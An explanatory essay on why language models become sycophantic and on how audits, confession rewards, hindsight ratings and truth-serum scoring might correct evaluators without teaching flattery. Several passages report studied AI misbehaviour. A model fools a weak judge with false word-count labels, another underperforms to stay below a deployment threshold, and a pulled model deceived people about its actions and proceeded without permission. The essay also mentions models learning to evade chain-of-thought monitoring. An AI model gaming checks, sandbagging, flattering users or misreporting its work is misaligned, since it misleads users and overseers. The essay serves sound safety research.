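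This part of the study is less convincing than the tests. The highest-scoring dataset for OLMo 3 consisted of mathematical word problems, including one about a farmer called Mr. Johnson who weighs his cows to check a news report. Such problems seem unlikely to teach a model to flatter. Yang and colleagues note that the highest-scoring datasets tend to mention named people and use cheerful words, so their measure may partly reflect these features. In the preference data, the preferred answers scored slightly higher than the rejected ones for all three models, so whoever or whatever chose them slightly preferred the pattern.

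People may not have chosen many of the preferred replies in these models' training data. One portion of OLMo 3's preference data is labelled as judged by a language model. Another consists of the pairs that Blank and colleagues studied, each with one reply from a large model and one from a small model, which nobody had compared. SmolLM3's data appears to include pairs of the same kind. A small effect of preference training in these models therefore doesn't show that human ratings would have a small effect. As a rough check, Yang and colleagues scored human-written replies from Reddit that other users had voted on. The more popular reply showed more of the sycophantic pattern in only about 52% of pairs.

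Human preferences could also have influenced the models earlier. Much of the fine-tuning data consists of answers written by larger commercial models, which had already been through preference training. Suppose a company trains a chatbot on people's ratings until it flatters, has it write 100,000 sample answers, and uses them to fine-tune a smaller model. The smaller model would flatter before anyone had rated its answers, and a test of its training stages would make fine-tuning look like the cause. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but can't rule it out, because the companies don't publish their training methods in enough detail. Their models are also small, with between 3 and 8 billion adjustable numbers, so the results may not apply to much larger ones.

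Two experiments by Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that sycophancy can increase without new human ratings. The first examined rubrics, the written criteria that developers give to AI evaluators. The researchers asked Claude to write rubrics for 20 admirable-sounding values, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. Some of the rubrics rewarded it anyway. The supportiveness rubric penalised answers that challenged the user's position, and the social harmony rubric rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

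For each of 20 values, the researchers trained one copy of a small model with a rubric that emphasised the value and another with a rubric that favoured its opposite. After 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the copies trained for the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for the copies trained for their opposites and 37.9% for a model trained with a neutral rubric. For all 20 values, the copy trained for the value agreed inappropriately more often than the copy trained for its opposite. The average gap grew from 0.3 points after 10 steps to 1.7 after 500 and 3.0 after 1,000, and it was still growing when training stopped.

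A difference of 3 points is small, and the researchers had picked values that seemed likely to increase sycophancy. With 20 values picked at random, the emphasised rubric sometimes produced more sycophancy and sometimes less. We therefore can't tell from the experiment how much sycophancy AI evaluators cause in commercial systems. But it shows that a company can't avoid the problem just by replacing its raters with an AI evaluator and a list of good qualities, because a person or model still has to interpret "supportive", and one natural interpretation includes not contradicting people.

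The second experiment involved no training. The researchers gave 14 models messages from invented users, each containing a doubtful claim. When they placed a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message, inappropriate agreement rose by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. Tetlock's subjects similarly shifted their opinions when they knew their listener's politics, although a model may do this only because people in its training data did.

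The GPT-4o update also changed how the model used memory. OpenAI had seen cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory did so in general. The effect of profiles that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found makes it more plausible that memory contributed to the failure, and so harder to blame only the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. However, their profiles were short, explicit and written for the study, whereas a real chatbot's memory may be sparse or wrong.

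The claim that human ratings are the main source of sycophancy is therefore unproven, and the evidence is against it in small open models. It could still be true of the large commercial models that generated much of the small models' training data. Testing that would require a company to release, or at least examine, copies of a large model from before and after it was trained on human ratings.

### Audits of an AI evaluator

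None of these studies isolates the effect of a human audit. In preference training, human choices usually supply the reward from the start, whereas an audit adjusts an evaluator that already has its own standard. Evidence that preference training can teach flattery makes it plausible that audits can too, but the effect could be much larger or smaller.

Some researchers have used human verdicts to audit evaluators of sycophancy, but not to retrain them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had three of their own team label 299 answers, and their AI grader matched the majority label on 275. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, compared an AI judge's sycophancy scores with 236 human ratings and reported good agreement. But his five raters included himself and three members of his family, and he says the raters agreed with one another much less than the judge agreed with their consensus.

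The retraining in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* came closer, but it used pairs of answers written to expose particular biases. A company's monthly sample of ordinary answers would contain few such pairs, and the company's raters might share those biases.

A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could train three copies of one chatbot against the same AI evaluator, leaving the evaluator unchanged for the first copy, regularly retraining it on users' ratings for the second, and retraining it on informed strangers' ratings for the third. They could then give each copy business plans containing known errors and count how often it praised them. If the evaluator drifts badly without retraining, the first copy might do worst even though nobody's approval had influenced it.

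The test would have to run long enough to include many audits. If each audit moved the evaluator a quarter of the remaining distance towards the raters' taste, one audit might have little visible effect on the chatbot. After twelve monthly audits, the evaluator would have moved about 97% of the way.

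## How can a check correct a judge without becoming its goal?

If regular audits teach an evaluator to reward flattery, a company can choose different judges, ask them a different question, or use their answers differently. Giving up audits won't solve the problem, because the evaluator may then drift.

### Choosing the judge

Smith's advice to seek out strangers was about choosing judges. A company can follow it by taking ratings from people other than the user who asked for help, but their lack of a stake may not be enough. In an invented example, a user who wrote a business plan notices the error in its cash-flow table 10 times in 100. She prefers the honest answer when she notices the error and the flattering one 70% of the time when she misses it, so she picks the flattering answer 63 times in 100. A stranger who knows no more about accounts misses the error just as often but then picks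 either answer equally often, so he picks the flattering one 45 times. An accountant with no stake in the plan, who notices the error 80 times in 100, picks the flattering answer only 10 times.

The evidence that outside raters do better is indirect. In the collections that Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared, people judging answers to their own questions favoured agreement with invalid moral claims far more than paid workers did, but the two groups also had different questions and instructions.

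*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a chatbot's output can shape an outside rater's beliefs just as it can shape the user's. If a chatbot falsely claims that a television has a particular feature, a rater who reads the conversation knows no more than the customer unless he also has the specifications. The rater may also lack facts that the user has. For example, she may have already corrected the cash-flow table and only want help with the marketing chapter.

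In experiments, accountability worked better when people did not know their audience's views. A hospital might therefore change its reviewers every year, so that the doctor would have to learn each new reviewer's tastes. Changing raters protects a chatbot less, because training on thousands of ratings teaches it the tastes that most raters share.

Who chooses the judge also matters. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations to assess its models and safeguards. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz approves of all four choices and quotes the terms for one, Apollo Research. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months, and Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain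 how the removals affect its conclusions. It can publish what it learns from OpenAI employees only if the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

These terms let Apollo report bad news. But OpenAI still controls much of the evidence, and an assessor that hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism.

### Asking about errors and outcomes

A rater who says which answer she prefers may be responding to its tone, its accuracy or both. A company can instead ask her whether the answer mentions that the business will run out of cash in March. The correct reply doesn't depend on how flattering the answer is. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that verifying one named fault is easier than finding and checking everything that might be wrong with an answer.

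The method covers only the errors somebody thought to ask about. A chatbot could mention every error on a list of twenty and still call a hopeless plan brilliant. Good advice, like generosity in Smith's account, is hard to reduce to exact rules.

A judge may also fail at an easy check. Barak and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model had to write texts with a set number of words in each sentence, such as a letter from a famous chef whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was a weaker model that counted badly. During training, the first model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence that did not have 12 words, and labels like this could fool the judge.

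A company can also ask for the rating later. Liang and colleagues argue that people who rate advice immediately are partly rating what they expect to happen, and a chatbot can raise their expectations without improving the outcome. Suppose a customer wants a television with an 8K screen, which shows very fine detail. Buying one that has it is worth 1 to her, buying one that lacks it is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. The set on offer has only a 10% chance of being 8K, but the chatbot persuades her that the chance is 90%. She expects a value of

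0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8,

although the true expected value is −0.8. An honest chatbot would lead her to buy nothing, for a value of 0. If she rates the conversation before the television arrives, the dishonest chatbot does better. If she rates it afterwards, the honest one usually does.

Waiting for real outcomes would be slow and could harm people, so Liang and colleagues simulated them. One language model gave shopping advice, while a larger one played the customer, chose what to buy and compared the quality of the service. The simulated customer judged the advice immediately in the ordinary version, but in the hindsight version it first learned how the purchase had turned out. The researchers collected 10,000 training comparisons each for advice on shopping, restaurants and courses.

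When one shopping assistant was trained on immediate ratings, its satisfaction scores rose while its real value to customers fell below zero. When it was trained on ratings made with hindsight from simulated outcomes, both rose. The simulated outcomes may be wrong, but the assistant gains nothing by misleading the customer about them as long as the simulation does not depend on the assistant's claims.

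Liang and colleagues then tested two trained shopping assistants on 200 people. Each person had a requirement, such as an 8K screen, and could ask the assistant about products before deciding whether to buy one. They rated the assistant, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, rated the assistant again, and could then return the product. The researchers scored a purchase −1 if it didn't meet the requirement. A purchase that did was scored as the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. Buying nothing scored 0.

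| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before people knew the outcome, they rated the two assistants almost equally. A company that audited the assistants with these ratings would have found no reason to prefer the second, although it was much more useful. Only the second assistant's early ratings clearly correlated with the value of people's decisions.

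The test covered only ten shopping scenarios with prewritten replies, and a language model produced the ratings used in training. Training on shopping alone had little effect on a general test of sycophancy, where the rate was 68.5% before training, 70% after training on immediate ratings and 66.7% after training on hindsight ratings. People in the study who bought nothing received no further information, so their second ratings couldn't show whether the assistant had talked them out of a good purchase.

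Hindsight helps only when the outcome shows whether the advice was good. The doctor who prescribed a useless drug would have received the same grateful letter a month later, because her patient recovered anyway. And if a chatbot can also influence what people believe about the outcome, a later rating may be no more accurate than an immediate one.

### Keeping the audit out of training

A company can also use audits only to check whether its evaluator has drifted. If experts find that the evaluator now praises plans with serious errors, engineers look for the cause, such as a faulty set of examples, but do not train the evaluator on the experts' verdicts. Similarly, the hospital could arrange an outside review that might lead to extra training for the doctor but would never be shown to the promotion committee.

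OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, applies a similar rule to the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before it answers. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, automated graders should not have access to this reasoning, so that models do not learn to evade monitoring. Graders can still be given the reasoning by accident, as happened in some of the OpenAI training discussed in Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

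An audit can become a target even if nobody trains on it. Suppose a company makes 20 versions of a chatbot each month, audits them all, releases the one with the highest score, and bases the next month's versions on it. Each score is the sum of the version's quality, the points raters add for flattery, and random noise. These three vary independently between versions, each with a standard deviation of 1.

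On average, the best of 20 such scores is about 3.2 points above the mean, and quality, flattery and noise each contribute a third of that lead. The company therefore gains about 1.1 points of quality and 1.1 points of flattery each month. The flattery accumulates because each month's gain is kept, while the noise is new every time. After a year, raters are giving the chatbot about 13 points more for flattery than they did at the start, though no training algorithm has seen an audit score.

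If the company discards only the worst 5% of versions and picks at random from the rest, flattery and quality each gain only about 0.06 points a month, because the audit doesn't distinguish between them. Using the audit less limits flattery, but it also gives up most of the improvement in quality.

In September 2026, OpenAI used tests to reject a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and cancelled its release. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report of an interview with OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had or had not done, and that it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI hopes to train the same base model further and use it for future releases.

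The tests gave OpenAI a reason to stop, but how much a later pass means depends on what has changed since. Suppose a test passes every honest model and catches 90% of deceptive ones. If half of a company's models are deceptive, about 9% of those that pass are deceptive. If 95% are deceptive, about two-thirds of those that pass are. In the second case, a company that keeps making models until one passes would probably release a deceptive one. A long run of failures suggests that most of a company's models are deceptive, so the company should find out why before trying again.

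### Rewarding confessions separately

People who fear punishment may hide their mistakes, so a hospital might let doctors report errors to someone who has no say in their promotion. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a similar arrangement for a language model. After the model answers a request, a second message asks it for a confession, in which it must list the explicit and implicit instructions its answer should have followed, assess whether it followed each one, and report anything it was unsure about.

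A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the original answer. A model that cheated on the task therefore keeps any reward it got by cheating and can earn more by admitting it.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and gave it tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. Averaged over the tests, it broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, including those with no violation. A model that broke instructions in 20% of cases and failed to confess in 4.4% would have hidden 22% of its violations.

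The experiment with the miscounted sentences is better evidence that confessions can resist the pressure to please a judge. OpenAI trained both the answers and the confessions against the same weak judge. The judge became worse at recognising answers that broke the instructions, but the confessions became more accurate, and by the end of training the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

Barak and colleagues explain this by comparing the rewards for lying and for telling the truth. In their example, a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming task and a 50% chance of tricking the judge, so it does better by cheating. If it then denies cheating, the denial may also succeed half the time. But the model can easily show how it cheated, and the judge can easily check that. If a confession convinces the judge more than half the time, it earns a higher reward than the denial.

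This reasoning works best for deliberate cheating that leaves evidence. OpenAI found that most unconfessed violations occurred when the model was confused or didn't realise it had made a mistake. Flattery may often go unconfessed for the same reasons. A chatbot that missed the error in the cash-flow table has nothing to confess. One that noticed the error but doesn't treat frank criticism as part of its instructions may still report that it followed them all.

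A confession can also describe what the model did but not why. In one test, the model read that developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. After confession training, it seemed to do worse on this test. Barak and colleagues found that in most of the apparent failures, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't explicitly say it had been trying to stay below the limit.

Confessions do not prevent misbehaviour, and OpenAI's experiments used relatively little computation and data. The method also requires developers not to use confessions against the model. If a company released whichever version confessed least, it would favour versions with few faults, but also versions good at hiding them.

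### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

Some questions have no answer that a judge can verify, such as whether the doctor was patient enough with a frightened man. If a hospital paid reviewers for agreeing with one another, each reviewer would have a reason to guess the popular answer. In 2004 Dražen Prelec proposed another method, the Bayesian truth serum. Each person answers the question and predicts what proportion of the group will give each answer. People earn more if their answer is more common than the group predicted.

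The score has two parts. The first, called the information score, is

log(actual share giving the answer / average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean. The second part rewards accurate predictions. It is zero if a person predicts the shares exactly and negative otherwise.

Suppose 100 people watch a recording of the doctor with the frightened man. Forty say she was impatient and predict that 30% of the group will say so. The other 60 say she was patient enough and predict that 15% will call her impatient.

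| Answer | Actual share | Average prediction | Information score | Prediction score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impatient | 40% | 19.8% | 0.70 | −0.02 | 0.68 |
| Patient enough | 60% | 78.6% | −0.27 | −0.18 | −0.45 |

The critics score higher despite being in the minority because their opinion is about twice as common as the group predicted. If all 100 people had praised the doctor, and all had predicted this with certainty, everyone would have scored zero.

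The method assumes that people treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Someone who found the doctor impatient will expect that opinion to be more common than someone who did not will. She should therefore expect the rest of the group to underestimate how common it is, so she should also expect to earn the most by reporting it honestly. Prelec showed that honest reporting is the best strategy in a very large group when everyone else is honest.

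The truth serum rewards people for saying what they believe, whether or not it is true. It might stop raters from choosing a flattering answer merely because they expect others to, but it would not stop raters who sincerely prefer that answer.

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used the method to train a language model without human raters. They wrote 1,000 true-or-false questions and added a user's opinion to each. A small model, SmolLM3, answered each training question 64 times, and each time predicted what percentage of people would say "true". The researchers treated the 64 answers as if they came from 64 people and rewarded each answer according to its score. Unlike the penalty for agreement that Shapira and colleagues propose, this method doesn't need a program to detect false beliefs.

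Before training, the model changed its answer to 23% of the test questions when the researchers added the user's opinion. After training, it changed 4%. Its accuracy on questions with the user's opinion rose from 80% to 93%, while its accuracy without the opinion fell by 2 points. The test had only 100 questions, and the researchers ran each experiment once.

The effect was less consistent in four other small models. On the true-or-false questions, three of them showed small changes that could have been due to chance, although one had little room to improve because it had changed only 10% of its answers before training. When the user kept up the pressure for five turns, all five models resisted longer, but the improvement was statistically clear in only three. Training SmolLM3 on examples with known correct answers reduced the rate of changed answers to 1% and took about one eightieth of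 the computation, so the truth serum is most useful when nobody knows the correct answers.

The results also don't fully fit the theory. Rewarding only the predictions reduced sycophancy nearly as much as the full method, even though that reward does not depend on the answer. Rewarding only the surprisingly common answers led the model to give the same answer to every question. A model like that never changes its answer under pressure, so it appears free of sycophancy even though it gets about half of the questions wrong. Mytsyk and colleagues had chosen which version of the model to keep by how often it changed its answers, and they discovered the failure only when they checked the model's accuracy.

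They acknowledge that their method would preserve a model's mistaken beliefs. The 64 answers all come from the same model, so the method is more like consulting one person's conscience 64 times than asking 64 strangers. It may encourage the model to report its own opinion in spite of the user, but it can't supply information the model lacks.

### How much should depend on the verdict

A check may need consequences to correct anything, but consequences also give people a reason to please the checker. Suppose the doctor's reviewers want her to read old notes, which would take her 4 hours a week and raise her chance of passing a review by 50 percentage points. She could instead spend 1 hour a week making her own notes look more thorough, which would raise her chance by 20 points. She has time for only one of these.

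If passing is worth R hours a week to her, reading the old notes is worth 0.5R − 4 and padding her own is worth 0.2R − 1. She does neither when R is below 5, pads when it is between 5 and 10, and reads when it is above 10. Raising the stakes therefore makes her behavior worse before it improves. If the reviewers can't tell padding from careful work, so that both raise her chance of passing by 50 percentage points, she will never read the old notes just to pass, however much depends on the review.

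These figures assume she cares only about passing. If treating her patients properly is itself worth 5 hours a week to her, she will read the old notes even if R is zero, as long as somebody tells her they matter. A review with no consequences is then enough, because it gives her information she wants.

A chatbot need not have any such wish, and ordinary training may not give it one. An audit can correct the chatbot only if somebody uses the results to change its training or instructions, or to decide whether to release it. But once developers change or reject models because of an audit, they also favour models that do well on it for the wrong reasons.
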